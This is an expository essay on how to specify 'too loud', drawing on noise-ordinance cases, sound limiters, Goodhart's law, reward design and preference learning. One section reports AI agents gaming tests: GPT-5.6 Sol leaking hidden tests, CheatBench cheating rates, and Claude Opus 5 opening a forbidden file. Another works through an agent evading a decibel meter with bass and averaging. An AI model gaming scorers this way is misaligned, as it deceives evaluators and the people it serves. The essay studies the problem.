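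Justice Marshall (1972) explained in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* that vague laws trap people who had no fair warning and leave police, judges and juries to make policy case by case. Such laws can also deter people from lawful speech because they can't tell where the boundary is.

The case arose from a demonstration by about 200 people outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, in 1969. The city fined Richard Grayned $25 under an ordinance against wilfully making noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" the good order of an adjacent school in session. Marshall called the question close but upheld the ordinance. He read "tends to disturb" as covering only actual or imminent disruption, and he thought people could easily measure a disturbance by its effect on normal school activities. He contrasted the ordinance with one in Cincinnati against conduct "annoying" to passers-by, which the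 Court had rejected the year before because it depended on a completely subjective test.

Rockford's ordinance specified the purpose that linguists say "too" depends on. It forbade noise that was too loud *for lessons*, so it needed no decibel figure. Witnesses still disagreed about what had happened. Prosecution witnesses said that hundreds of pupils had lined the windows to watch, while defence witnesses said the demonstrators were quiet and the only noise came from police loudspeakers.

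In the same judgment, the Court struck down a second, far more precise Rockford ordinance. It banned demonstrations within 150 feet of a school from half an hour before the session until half an hour after it, which anyone could have checked with a tape measure and a watch. Although these limits were clear, the ordinance exempted peaceful picketing in labour disputes, and the Court held that this denied other demonstrators equal treatment.

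### A technician at the mixing desk

New York City tried a numerical limit before it relied on human judgement. From 1979 the group Rock Against Racism held yearly concerts at a bandshell in Central Park, near a lawn the city had set aside for quiet recreation. In 1984 officials monitored the sound at the edge of the concert ground and warned the group that they would revoke its permit if the sound exceeded specific limits. It exceeded acceptable levels for long periods, and the city issued two citations. When the power was eventually cut, the audience became abusive.

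When drawing up its 1986 guidelines, the city considered a single decibel limit for all performers but rejected it. According to Justice Kennedy (1989) in *Ward et al. v. Rock Against Racism*, the city's reason was that the effect of a given sound level on listeners varies with air temperature, foliage, audience size and similar factors. This is a good objection to a limit measured near the stage, but a weaker one to a limit measured on the lawn, where the reading would already reflect the effects of air temperature and foliage.

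The city instead supplied its own sound system and an experienced technician to run it. Its guidelines set no numerical volume limit, and the technician's aim was to provide good sound while respecting nearby residents and the quiet lawn. In practice the technician followed the performers' wishes about the balance between instruments and voices, and conferred with the organisers before turning anything down. The music also had to reach everyone in the concert ground, so it could be too quiet as well as too loud. The trial court found that all the performers who used the system in 1986, from grand opera to reggae, were pleased with the sound.

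Kennedy upheld the guidelines. He accepted that they were flexible and gave officials considerable discretion, but wrote that the Constitution had never required "perfect clarity and precise guidance". The Court decided only that the city could reasonably think a technician works better than a meter, and that it didn't have to choose the method least restrictive of speech.

Marshall, who had upheld the Rockford ordinance, dissented from Kennedy's opinion. He pointed out that the technician made hundreds of decisions during a performance, with no definite standards to follow and "no time for appeal in the middle of a song". He also warned that people who call a sound too loud may really be objecting to the music, and in a footnote he quoted the musicologist Nicolas Slonimsky's remark that new music "always sounds loud to old ears". He added that the National Park Service had managed thousands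 of events by monitoring sound at the perimeter, talking to organisers and turning off the power if necessary.

The household agent has much the same job as this technician, and Marshall's complaint applies to it too. An agent with good judgement might satisfy everyone for years without a written test, but a guest who suspected it of bias against hip-hop would have no written standard to check its decisions against.

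### "Unreasonably loud" in Virginia Beach

Virginia Beach made it a crime to create "any unreasonably loud, disturbing and unnecessary noise", or noise that would disturb "reasonable persons". Police repeatedly cited the Peppermint Beach Club, which played music on the ground floor of a hotel. A police captain testified that officers judged noise by their background, experience and "knowledge of the dynamics of the moment". Others mentioned the weather, the background noise and the time of day.

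These factors are sensible ones for judging loudness, but in *Tanner v. City of Virginia Beach*, Justice Keenan (2009), writing for the Supreme Court of Virginia, held the whole ordinance void for vagueness. What it prohibited depended on the "subjective tolerances, perceptions, and sensibilities of the listener", and referring to reasonable people didn't help, because each officer had to decide who was reasonable and what would annoy them. The city replied that criminal law routinely uses the reasonable person standard. Keenan answered that elsewhere the standard is used to assess police conduct, not to tell citizens what they may do. That answer is doubtful, since crimes of negligence also depend on what a reasonable person would have done.

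The facts of enforcement explain the result better. *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Ortiz, Ryan and colleagues, 2010) was written by the club owners' lawyers to win their case, but it quotes the trial court's finding that enforcement was "selective and uneven". Police had charged the club without a specific citizen complaint, while a witness who said he had complained over a hundred times about outdoor music saw no action against anyone.

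One item on the ordinance's list of offences banned excessive noise beside a school in session if it unreasonably interfered with the school's work. This ban closely resembled the ordinance Marshall had upheld, but the court struck it down with the rest because the list defined every item as an example of "loud, disturbing and unnecessary noise".

Within four weeks the city had adopted a different law. According to Ortiz and colleagues, it set separate limits, mostly in decibels, for day and night, flats, vehicles, construction equipment and "noise-sensitive areas". The vehicle limits distinguished cars from motorcycles, and roads with speed limits above 35 miles per hour from slower ones. Between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., a restaurant or bar could not exceed 75 dB(A), measured from any public area, and its sound could not be "plainly audible and discernable" 50 feet from its walls. The second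 test can be applied by ear. It resembles one that a police captain had introduced in 2007, under which officers acted if they could hear a bar's music from across the street. The trial court had found that the captain's test didn't stop enforcement from being subjective.

The city later tried to rely less on meters. According to the City of Virginia Beach's *Proposed Amendments to Noise Ordinance*, the council considered a broader "plainly audible" test in 2022, with a $250 civil fine for a first offence. After several surveys and public meetings, the council rejected the proposal by six votes to five.

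The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision, as the law firm Sands Anderson's *Is the "Reasonable Person" Dead in Virginia?* reports. Other places in Virginia had similar trouble. The firm's *Noise Ordinances Being Struck Down Post-Tanner* describes how Richmond wrote a new ordinance after the ruling, but a local court struck that down as vague too. Lawyers at the firm doubted that decibel limits would solve the problem, because ordinary people may not understand a meter reading any better than "reasonable person". A bar owner can buy a meter, but someone shouting in the street at midnight does not know whether their voice measures 60 or 70 dB(A).

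Warren County had convicted Julia Souter because neighbours could hear her dogs' "frequent or habitual" barking across property boundaries. Judge Powell (2011), in *Julia Souter v. County of Warren*, reversed the conviction because the ban on barking depended on a general clause much like the one in Virginia Beach. Judge Alston agreed only because he had to follow the earlier decision. He thought "frequent or habitual" was clear enough, and noted that a numerical version would need a timer and a counter. He added that no legislature could list every circumstance it meant to forbid.

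The county had already rewritten its law, and the new version forbids continuous or repeated barking for 15 minutes by day or 10 minutes at night. It also has a general clause against making noise "without compelling reason" that is likely, "considering the time of day", to disturb a person of ordinary sensibilities. The drafters added numbers for the common cases and kept a standard for everything else, much as Kaplow's argument implies they should. It is unclear whether the general clause would survive another challenge.

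Local governments are still choosing between decibel limits and tests that rely on a listener's judgement. The City of Raleigh's *Community Feedback on Commercial Establishment Sound* (2025) reports that the North Carolina city adopted decibel limits in October 2025 that vary by day, hour and location. In Virginia, Leesburg's town council was due to discuss a proposal in February 2026 to replace the "subjective" test of plain audibility with a decibel limit, according to the Town of Leesburg's *Potential Changes to Noise Ordinance for Amplified Outdoor Music*. Each permit would also specify where officials would measure the sound, so that a venue could test its speakers beforehand.

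These cases are limited evidence about specification because judges asked whether the laws were clear and fair enough to punish people under, not whether they picked out the sounds that really were too loud. Still, Virginia's experience matches reading B's prediction that a town that must put its standard into numbers will end up with a long list of places, hours and machines, and will keep amending it.

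### Limits on advertisements and sonic booms

Numerical rules work better when they cover one kind of sound. The Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation (CALM) Act of 2010 required the Federal Communications Commission to stop television advertisements from being louder than the programmes around them. Congress adopted a technical standard from the Advanced Television Systems Committee, an industry body, instead of choosing a decibel figure. The standard uses an algorithm to estimate perceived loudness. Stations measure the average loudness of a whole advertisement and match it to the usual level of the programme's dialogue.

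This rule handles context sensibly because it compares the advertisement with the programme. Viewers set their own volume, and the broadcaster doesn't need to know whether a child is asleep. But the change from programme to advertisement can be unpleasant even when their average loudness matches. Suppose the dialogue and the advertisement both average −24 on the standard's scale, whose units are equivalent to decibels, and the last scene before the break is a whispered conversation at −40. The station has complied with the rule, but the advertisement starts 16 decibels above the whispering, which sounds about three times as loud.

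Viewers kept complaining, and in 2025 the FCC asked for comments on whether its rules were working. We can't tell from the complaints how often stations break the rule, since some may be about advertisements that obey it or about streaming services, which the Act doesn't cover. In October 2025, California passed a law to extend the same idea to streaming from July 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Thomas Umberg, said it was inspired by a baby woken by a loud advertisement.

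The rules on supersonic flight show how regulation can move closer to what people care about. Since 1973 the United States has generally banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. The ban limits speed, but the sonic boom is what bothers people on the ground. In July 2026 the FAA proposed allowing such flights if the pressure of the boom stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot.

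That is about 5.3 pascals, or 108 decibels when converted to a sound level. This isn't comparable with 108 dB(A) at a party, because a boom lasts a fraction of a second and much of its energy is at frequencies people hear poorly. Concorde's boom was roughly 2 pounds per square foot, about 18 times the proposed limit.

Peak pressure is a better proxy than speed, but it is imperfect because a boom whose pressure rises more abruptly sounds louder than another with the same peak. A limit on each boom also doesn't determine how many a town should have to hear in a day. A pressure limit would determine whether an aircraft may fly but, like the DNL 65 threshold, not whether the people below find it too loud.

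### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Contracts have gaps for much the same reasons as reward functions, but the parties usually cope with them. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield ask why, and whether machines could do the same.

One of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase stands in the way, and the designer forgot to account for vases in the reward. The robot knocks it over because going round would take longer. A human worker would walk round the vase even if the contract didn't mention it. The worker knows that people don't like having their things broken, that an employer could demand compensation, and that a court could read a duty of care into the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that shared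 norms and institutions fill the gaps in the worker's contract in this way, while the robot has only its reward to guide it.

The comparison explains why a short instruction such as "don't let it get too loud" works between people. It also helps explain why reading B is less alarming in ordinary life than in theory, since people rarely need a complete text.

Virginia Beach had police officers, courts and shared norms, yet its officers interpreted "unreasonably loud" inconsistently. Giving a machine access to human institutions would pass on their faults too.

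Enforcement is a bigger problem for the analogy. A standard can guide a bar owner because the owner expects a judge to apply it later and wants to avoid a fine. The threat of a fine doesn't change a household agent's behaviour unless its designers have built a corresponding penalty into its training. Fining the company that made the agent would give the company a reason to supply the missing terms, but its engineers would still have to write a specification or find a way for the machine to learn one.

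Advice from economics may not carry over either. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only part of a job, strong incentives for that part can draw effort away from the rest. A fixed wage may then be better, but this works for people who have other reasons to do the job well, such as pride or the hope of promotion. An agent whose only goal is its reward would have no reason to do anything if that reward were fixed.

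In other respects, machines are easier to deal with than contracting parties. A resident can change the agent's instructions without negotiating, whereas a builder can refuse new terms or charge for them. People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose to exploit them later, which a volume control cannot do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider AI systems that can act strategically, and this last advantage would not apply to them.

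Their claim that machines lack human norms also needs updating, because language models have learned a great deal about norms from human writing. But the worker in the example both knows about the vase and cares about the consequences of breaking it.

### Norms that differ from the written rule

A machine would have to learn a community's norms before it could follow them, and the written law can be a poor guide to those norms. Someone who read only the Virginia Beach code would not have learned about the captain's test or that the police largely ignored outdoor stages.

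*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules from "silly" ones, which people enforce even though breaking them has no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. For example, a household might ban Christmas songs before December, at any volume. An engineer would be tempted to leave such a rule out.

Their simulations suggest a reason to keep it. People want to know whether others in their group will enforce the important rules, but they seldom see those rules tested. If an important rule comes up in 5 of every 100 encounters, an observer gets five chances to see whether anyone objects to a violation. If silly rules come up in another 45, the observer gets 50 chances. In the model, groups with silly rules were more robust when members became less confident in enforcement, and adapted faster. The advantage depends on the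 silly rules being easy to follow, and simulations are only weak evidence about real societies.

This makes complaints about Christmas songs useful evidence for the household agent of whose objections count and who backs them up. But learning norms from enforcement is also risky. An agent that relied on police citations in Virginia Beach might have concluded that a nightclub should turn its music down even if nobody complained, and that an outdoor stage could ignore a hundred complaints.

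## What happens when a machine optimises against a fixed limit?

Some venues rely entirely on a machine to enforce a noise limit. A sound limiter measures the room's sound level with a microphone and cuts the power to the band's equipment if the level stays above a preset threshold for several seconds. Digital DJ Tips' *How Can I Deal With Noise Limits At A DJ Gig?* gives the example of 85 dB for ten seconds. Coloured lights usually warn the performers when they are close to the threshold. According to the website Last Minute Musicians, the power comes back after about a minute, and some city-centre venues fit limiters because the council orders them to after neighbours complain.

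A limiter applies the same test to every band, so it avoids the main fault of the police in Virginia Beach. Performers can also watch its lights and turn down in time.

A sound limiter also stops performances that nobody minds. Showbott's *All You Need to Know About Sound Limiters* complains that clapping or a rowdy audience can be enough to trip one, so applause for a best man's speech might cut the power. An acoustic drum kit can also trip the limiter, but cutting the power doesn't make the drums any quieter. The reading also depends on where the microphone hangs. Stage Supply's advice to bands explains that a sensor three metres above a drum kit in a low barn measures the kit, while a band can play much louder if the sensor is twelve metres away over the dance floor. It warns bands never to touch the sensor, but doesn't object to their moving the sound away from it. The band can then get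 a lower reading while playing just as loudly, without reducing the noise for the neighbours.

### Two ways to beat the meter

Suppose the resident tells the household agent to maximise the guests' enjoyment while keeping the sound level in the living room, averaged over each hour, at or below 70 dB(A). The guests like loud music and strong bass. A child is asleep upstairs, and a neighbour is revising for an exam on the other side of a thin wall.

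The agent can first exploit the limit by turning up the bass. A-weighting takes about 30 dB off a 50 Hz tone, so a tone at 95 dB measures about 65 dB(A), 5 dB below the limit. In the living room this reading is roughly right, since on the standard equal-loudness curves the tone sounds about as loud as a 1,000 Hz tone at 69 dB. The neighbour is worse off, because walls block low notes less well than high ones. Suppose the wall takes 40 dB off a 1,000 Hz tone but only 15 dB off a 50 Hz tone, and both measure 65 dB(A) in the living room. The high tone then reaches the neighbour at 25 dB, which is quieter than a whisper, while the low tone arrives at 80 dB and sounds about as loud as a 1,000 Hz tone at 43 dB.

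The second opportunity is the averaging. If the agent plays ten seconds of music at 95 dB(A) and then almost nothing for the rest of the hour, the average is:

95 + 10 log₁₀(10 / 3,600) = 69.4 dB(A)

This complies with the limit but wakes the child. Few guests would want only ten seconds of music an hour, but the agent can also comply with a more practical schedule. If the guests talk quietly over dinner for fifty minutes, it can play dance music at almost 78 dB(A) for the other ten.

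Averages also cause trouble for sound engineers who are trying to comply. In *Enhanced Sound Level Monitoring at Live Events by Measuring Audio Program Loudness*, Digby and Hill (2024) point out that nobody can predict the average accurately without knowing what the band will play next. They propose also giving the engineer a live loudness meter.

The resident could close both loopholes by adding a limit on unweighted decibels and another on the loudest moment. A limiter that acts after ten seconds has a different gap, because the agent could play nine seconds at any volume, drop below the threshold for a moment and start again. Whether the patching ever ends depends on what the agent controls. A short list of limits may be enough if it controls only a volume knob, but an agent that composes the sound itself chooses tens of thousands of numbers every second, so it has far more ways to keep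 the meter's reading under the limit.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure". In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, two of which apply to the living-room example. First, dB(A) is a fair guide to how much ordinary records disturb people because their bass and treble are in familiar proportions, but the agent can pick unusual sounds for which it is a poor guide. Second, selection alone can make the measure misleading. If the agent tries a thousand mixes and keeps the one that guests enjoy most for a given reading, it will tend to keep a mix for which the meter reads too low.

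### When leaving something out is costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when optimising an incomplete reward must lead to a bad outcome. In its model, the world has *L* attributes that people want more of, such as the guests' enjoyment and the child's rest. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designer gives the machine a reward that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the machine maximises this reward.

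If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute that the reward leaves out will be at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it, use the freed resources on something the reward includes, and score higher.

A small example with invented units shows how bad this can get. The guests' enjoyment is *g*, the child's rest is *r*, and the household's true utility is *g* + *r*. The limit on resources is exp(*g*) + exp(*r*) ≤ 2. Both *g* and *r* start at 0, and the reward depends only on *g*.

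| Child's rest, *r* | Highest possible enjoyment, *g* | True utility, *g* + *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.490 | −0.51 |
| −5 | 0.690 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 0.693 | −9.31 |

Going from −5 to −10 raises the guests' enjoyment by 0.003 units and reduces the child's rest by 5 units. The machine makes this change because its reward goes up.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for every reward of this kind, and for every method of optimising it, under two conditions. First, any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or bad (formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact for every *u*). Second, some attribute omitted from the reward must be able to fall far enough. The machine will then eventually push utility below any level you name.

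The paper's illustration is milder than its theorem. A recommender system has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, their squares can't add up to more than 100, and the reward counts only the first two. Suppose the system starts at 2, 2, 6 and 6, with a utility of 16. As it optimises, utility can first rise to 20, when all four are at 5, before falling to 14.1, when the first two are at about 7.1 and the others at zero. The loss is limited because squaring breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. Once an attribute is below zero, lowering it further uses up resources instead of freeing them.

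Other assumptions may fail in a household. A child's night can only get so bad, and if *r* could not fall below −1 in the table, the damage would stop at 0.51. If the bedroom were soundproof, the guests could enjoy themselves without disturbing the child. The theorem also requires a reward that always rises with the quantities it includes. A limit does not provide one, since a machine whose only task is to stay below 70 dB(A) gains nothing more once it does. The pressure comes from the guests' enjoyment, which the agent maximises under the limit.

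Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that designers have to leave something out, on the grounds that nobody can practically list everything people care about. Their theorem doesn't prove this assumption, so it is no evidence for reading B, that nobody can write the description in advance. It does show the harm that could result if reading B is true.

### Treating the written rule as evidence

An incomplete reward does less damage if the machine doesn't take it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the machine should treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

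P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × true value of the behaviour it produces in those situations)

The number *β* stands for how good the designer is at this. The machine then uses Bayes' rule to infer which rewards the designer might have meant. A listener who hears "it's loud in here" reasons in much the same way, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves draw the parallel with language.

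Suppose the resident settled on 70 dB(A) after a few evenings of ordinary records. The resident may really have cared about the weighted average, the unweighted level or the loudest moment. If all three rules would have led to the same behaviour on those evenings, an agent that started with equal probabilities for them should still give each one third. The 50 Hz tone complies with the weighted-average rule but may well break the unweighted one, so an agent that plans for the worst of the three would not play the tone.

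Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the reward told a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The test map was 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten might be there. A robot that followed the reward literally might drive through it. In the simple versions, where the robot had a separate indicator for each type of ground, the inference reliably kept it out of the lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors whose readings matched on the designer's map but differed on lava, much like the weighted and unweighted readings, and it went to the target where both sensors matched. All the methods did worse when the robot had to identify the ground using only a classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target.

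The method has a drawback, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The household agent might mute the smoke alarm, because no alarm went off on the evenings when the resident was choosing the limit. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) offers some help by letting designers write a separate reward for each of several situations, which the machine then combines. The resident could then set one limit for parties and another for Sunday evenings.

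The true reward also has to be among the candidates, or close to one of them. If nobody thought of unweighted decibels, the agent won't consider them and the tone gets through. The designer still needs some foresight, though listing what might matter is easier than saying exactly how much each thing matters.

### Models that satisfy the scorer

Lavaland and boat-racing games are old and simple, but current language models also find ways to score well without doing what people wanted. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, met the problem when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In some runs GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the test instead of doing the task. For example, it packed code into its interim submissions that revealed information about a hidden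 set of tests. The estimate depends on what METR does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Part of the trouble is a shortage of long tasks, since only five of the 228 in the test suite take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder reports. But the same model on the same tasks also gets results that differ by a factor of more than twenty, depending on one decision about scoring. METR's definition of cheating refers to the "expected evaluation constraints", so somebody has to judge what a task's author expected. This is the difficulty in reading D, that even a right text doesn't settle its own application. (OpenAI reviewed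 the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.)

To measure cheating directly, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, gave nine AI agents assignments with a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent competes in a tournament where it must use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, and a file with the coordinates is left where the agent can find it. Noticing the file is acceptable, but trying to read it counts as cheating. Average cheating rates across ten categories ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, though even Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematical research runs.

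What counts as cheating, like what counts as "too loud", depends on the situation. Looking up an existing proof is fine if someone just wants the proof, but not in a job interview. Phan and colleagues mostly left such expectations unstated, because people do too. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit one's own work often reduced cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher with the reminder.

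Misunderstanding did not explain all of the agents' cheating. In one run, after seven protein designs had been rejected, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next step. This is only one case, but it shows the gap Soares described between knowing what someone intends and acting on it.

These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where nobody has set out to tempt them. Unclear instructions may also explain some of the cheating. An earlier chess test asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, and cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues instead asked them to demonstrate their ability against other players. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, likewise concludes that the main uncertainty is how models would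 behave under natural conditions. However, one incident did spread beyond a test in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Phan and colleagues report that reward gaming was a contributing factor.

Training appears to make the problem worse. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unwanted. In one, a customer-service agent could protect its ratings by sending the feedback link to friendly customers more often than to rude ones. The paper compares four pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later model gamed its instructions more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average rise was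 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the rise comes from greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to game it. Asking models to reason for longer also raised the rate of gaming slightly.

Forbidding the specific trick brought gaming close to zero in a setting about sales quotas, but helped less in coding. As Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out, they knew which trick to forbid, and in real use nobody would know every trick. This is good evidence for the difficulty reading B describes. Still, making the test environment harder to exploit cut exploits by 87.7% in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), according to *Every Model Cheats* (2026).

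Engineers have a strong reason to keep training machines on things they can measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. A program can check a decibel reading more easily than it can check whether the music was too loud.

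### When a crude limit is good enough

A crude limit can work if the people subject to it don't try very hard to get round it. A wedding band has one evening and a few instruments, and it wants to be hired again, so the worst it does may be to move the drums away from the sensor. The limit's success with a band is weak evidence that it would work on an agent that composes its own sound, and weaker still if the agent's designers train it harder on the same reward.

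Frequent correction also helps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine may destroy any amount of one thing for a tiny gain in another, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it instead gives up one thing only as far as it needs to for another, and its reward includes the things people currently care about most, then small enough steps make people better off. People can keep making themselves better off by updating the reward, provided the machine doesn't change the world faster than they can react.

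The ten-second burst fails this condition because it is over before anyone can object. The resident could prevent it by limiting how fast the volume may rise. At one decibel every ten seconds, going from 65 to 95 dB(A) takes five minutes, which gives the parents plenty of time to shout, but only if they are at home.

A fixed limit also works better when it caps whatever causes the harm. The International Telecommunication Union's *Guidelines for safe listening at venues and events* (2024) are meant to protect audiences from hearing loss. Averaging mostly suits that purpose, since the damage depends largely on total sound energy. By NIOSH's rule, a person can safely spend about 48 minutes a day at 95 dB(A), so a ten-second burst uses up about a third of one per cent of the daily allowance. The hourly average gives the burst little weight, which is appropriate for protecting the guests' hearing.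 To protect the child's sleep, the resident would do better to put a microphone in the bedroom and cap the loudest moment there, though the neighbour would need one as well.

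## Can a machine learn the standard from people's choices?

Each time a resident turns the volume knob, they give evidence of what they want, so the household agent could try to learn the standard from these adjustments even if the resident can't write a good volume rule. Soares suggested this kind of learning for standards that nobody can formally define. Loudness is a good test of his suggestion because manufacturers already sell hearing aids that learn how each wearer likes things to sound.

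### From choices to scores

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a short history. The first methods picked the reward function under which the person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. But people make mistakes, so most later methods assume that people tend to choose what is better for them, with random errors:

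P(choice) ∝ exp(value of the choice)

Suppose that over 100 quiet evenings the resident leaves the speakers at 60 dB(A) on 60 evenings, and at 50 dB(A) and 70 dB(A) on 20 evenings each. On this assumption, 60 dB(A) is worth ln(60/20), or about 1.1 points, more than either of the other levels. A difference of 1.1 points means only that the resident chooses one level three times as often as the other.

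A log of knob positions is messy evidence, since the resident may have left the volume where it was out of laziness. The agent can get cleaner evidence by playing two levels and asking which is better. The usual way to turn the answers into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write as:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = exp(*u*(*a*)) / (exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*)))

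Here *u* is the score, and only differences in score matter. Two options with equal scores each win half the time. An option that is 1 point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is 3 points ahead wins 95%.

Suppose the resident prefers 60 dB(A) to 70 in 8 comparisons out of 10, and 60 to 50 in 7 out of 10. The agent can set *u*(60) at 0 and work out the rest:

- *u*(70) = −ln(8/2) = −1.39
- *u*(50) = −ln(7/3) = −0.85

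The scores for 50 and 70 differ by 0.54, so the model predicts that the resident would prefer 50 to 70 about 63% of the time. The resident has never compared those two levels, but the agent can test the prediction by offering both. With more options, there is usually no set of scores that matches all the answers exactly, so a computer searches for the scores that make the observed answers most probable.

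AI companies train chatbots in much the same way, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters pick the better of two answers, a reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

Comparisons rank sound levels but don't show which ones are too loud. With a child asleep, the resident will prefer 70 over 80 and 60 over 70, though all three may be too loud. This hardly matters if the agent only has to find the best level. If it has to decide whether somebody else's music is too loud, it also needs the answer to a question such as "Would you rather have this or silence?"

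### Hearing aids that learn from their wearers

An audiologist normally fits a hearing aid by measuring the faintest sounds a person can hear at each frequency, then using a formula to calculate the amplification that suits an average person with that hearing loss. But Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues (2021), in *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound*, cite a summary of 189 adult users whose preferred amplification varied by about 15 dB, even with extreme cases excluded. On the sone scale of perceived loudness, an increase of 15 dB makes a sound nearly three times as loud. *Personalization of Hearing Aid Fitting Based on Adaptive Dynamic Range Optimization* (2022) cites reports that nearly half of users prefer settings other than the prescribed ones.

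The audiologist can adjust the settings afterwards, but only if the wearer can describe what is wrong and the audiologist can translate the description into decibels. Balling and colleagues consider both tasks difficult, and note that users are much more systematic in choosing between two sounds than in describing what they like. The users' knowledge of what they like is therefore tacit in the sense that matters for alignment.

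Their employer, the Danish manufacturer Widex, sells a feature that relies on such choices. A wearer who is unhappy with the sound opens a phone app, listens to two settings, and moves a slider to show which is better and by how much. The app adjusts bass, middle and treble in 13 steps each, which gives 2,197 possible settings. These form about 2.4 million pairs, but the app stops after at most 24 comparisons.

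The app needs so few questions because it treats the wearer's preference as a function over the 2,197 settings and assumes that similar settings will please the wearer about equally, so each answer also gives information about neighbouring settings. After each answer, the app updates its estimate of the whole function and picks the next pair according to how much it could improve on the best setting so far. With yes-or-no answers, even a perfectly consistent listener could need 12 questions to single out one of 2,197 settings, since 11 answers can distinguish only 2,048. The slider helps because each response gives more information than a yes or no.

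Jensen, Hau and colleagues, in *Perceptual Effects of Adjusting Hearing-Aid Gain by Means of a Machine-Learning Approach* (2019), tested the feature on 20 people with hearing loss. The participants made 20 comparisons for each of 12 recorded scenes, such as music, traffic and a busy café. On a later visit, they rated recordings made with the resulting settings and with the hearing aid's automatic setting from 0 to 100. Neither they nor the experimenter knew which setting was which. The automatic setting sorts sounds into 11 classes and applies a predefined adjustment for each.

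| What people rated | Automatic setting | After 20 comparisons | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound quality (music) | 60.0 | 66.5 | 6.5 |
| Listening comfort, all four scenes | 45.2 | 49.6 | 4.4 (not significant) |
| Listening comfort, traffic noise only | 43.8 | 54.1 | 10.3 |
| Speech clarity | 48.6 | 49.5 | 0.9 (not significant) |

These gains are modest. With the automatic classes switched off, music scored only 32.6, so a fixed rule that took account of context had added about 27 points, four times as much as learning from the individual added afterwards. This comparison slightly overstates the rule's benefit, because the hearing aid treated music as noise and suppressed it until the classifier recognised it. Although the average rating rose with learning, two participants rated their own learned settings for music substantially below the automatic ones.

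The instructions mattered as well. Jensen and colleagues told participants to judge comfort partly by the balance between the surroundings and the people nearby, and found a benefit only in traffic. An earlier study defined comfort more in terms of whether one could tolerate the sound for a long time, and found a comfort benefit of almost 20 points. Other differences between the studies may explain some of this, but a machine that learns from people's choices still depends on how the question is worded. Nobody had asked participants about manners, but some said that they found it "impolite to listen in on private conversations" in the café recordings, and the researchers suspect that this made their answers less consistent.

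Evidence from daily life is weaker. In a survey of 118 experienced users who wore Widex hearing aids, 53 had tried the feature. More than 70% of those 53 said it had improved the sound in at least one place, and almost 80% would recommend it. But they knew they were using it, and Balling and colleagues, who reported the survey, all work for the manufacturer or its parent company. They suggest that a feeling of control may make people more satisfied, whatever happens to the sound.

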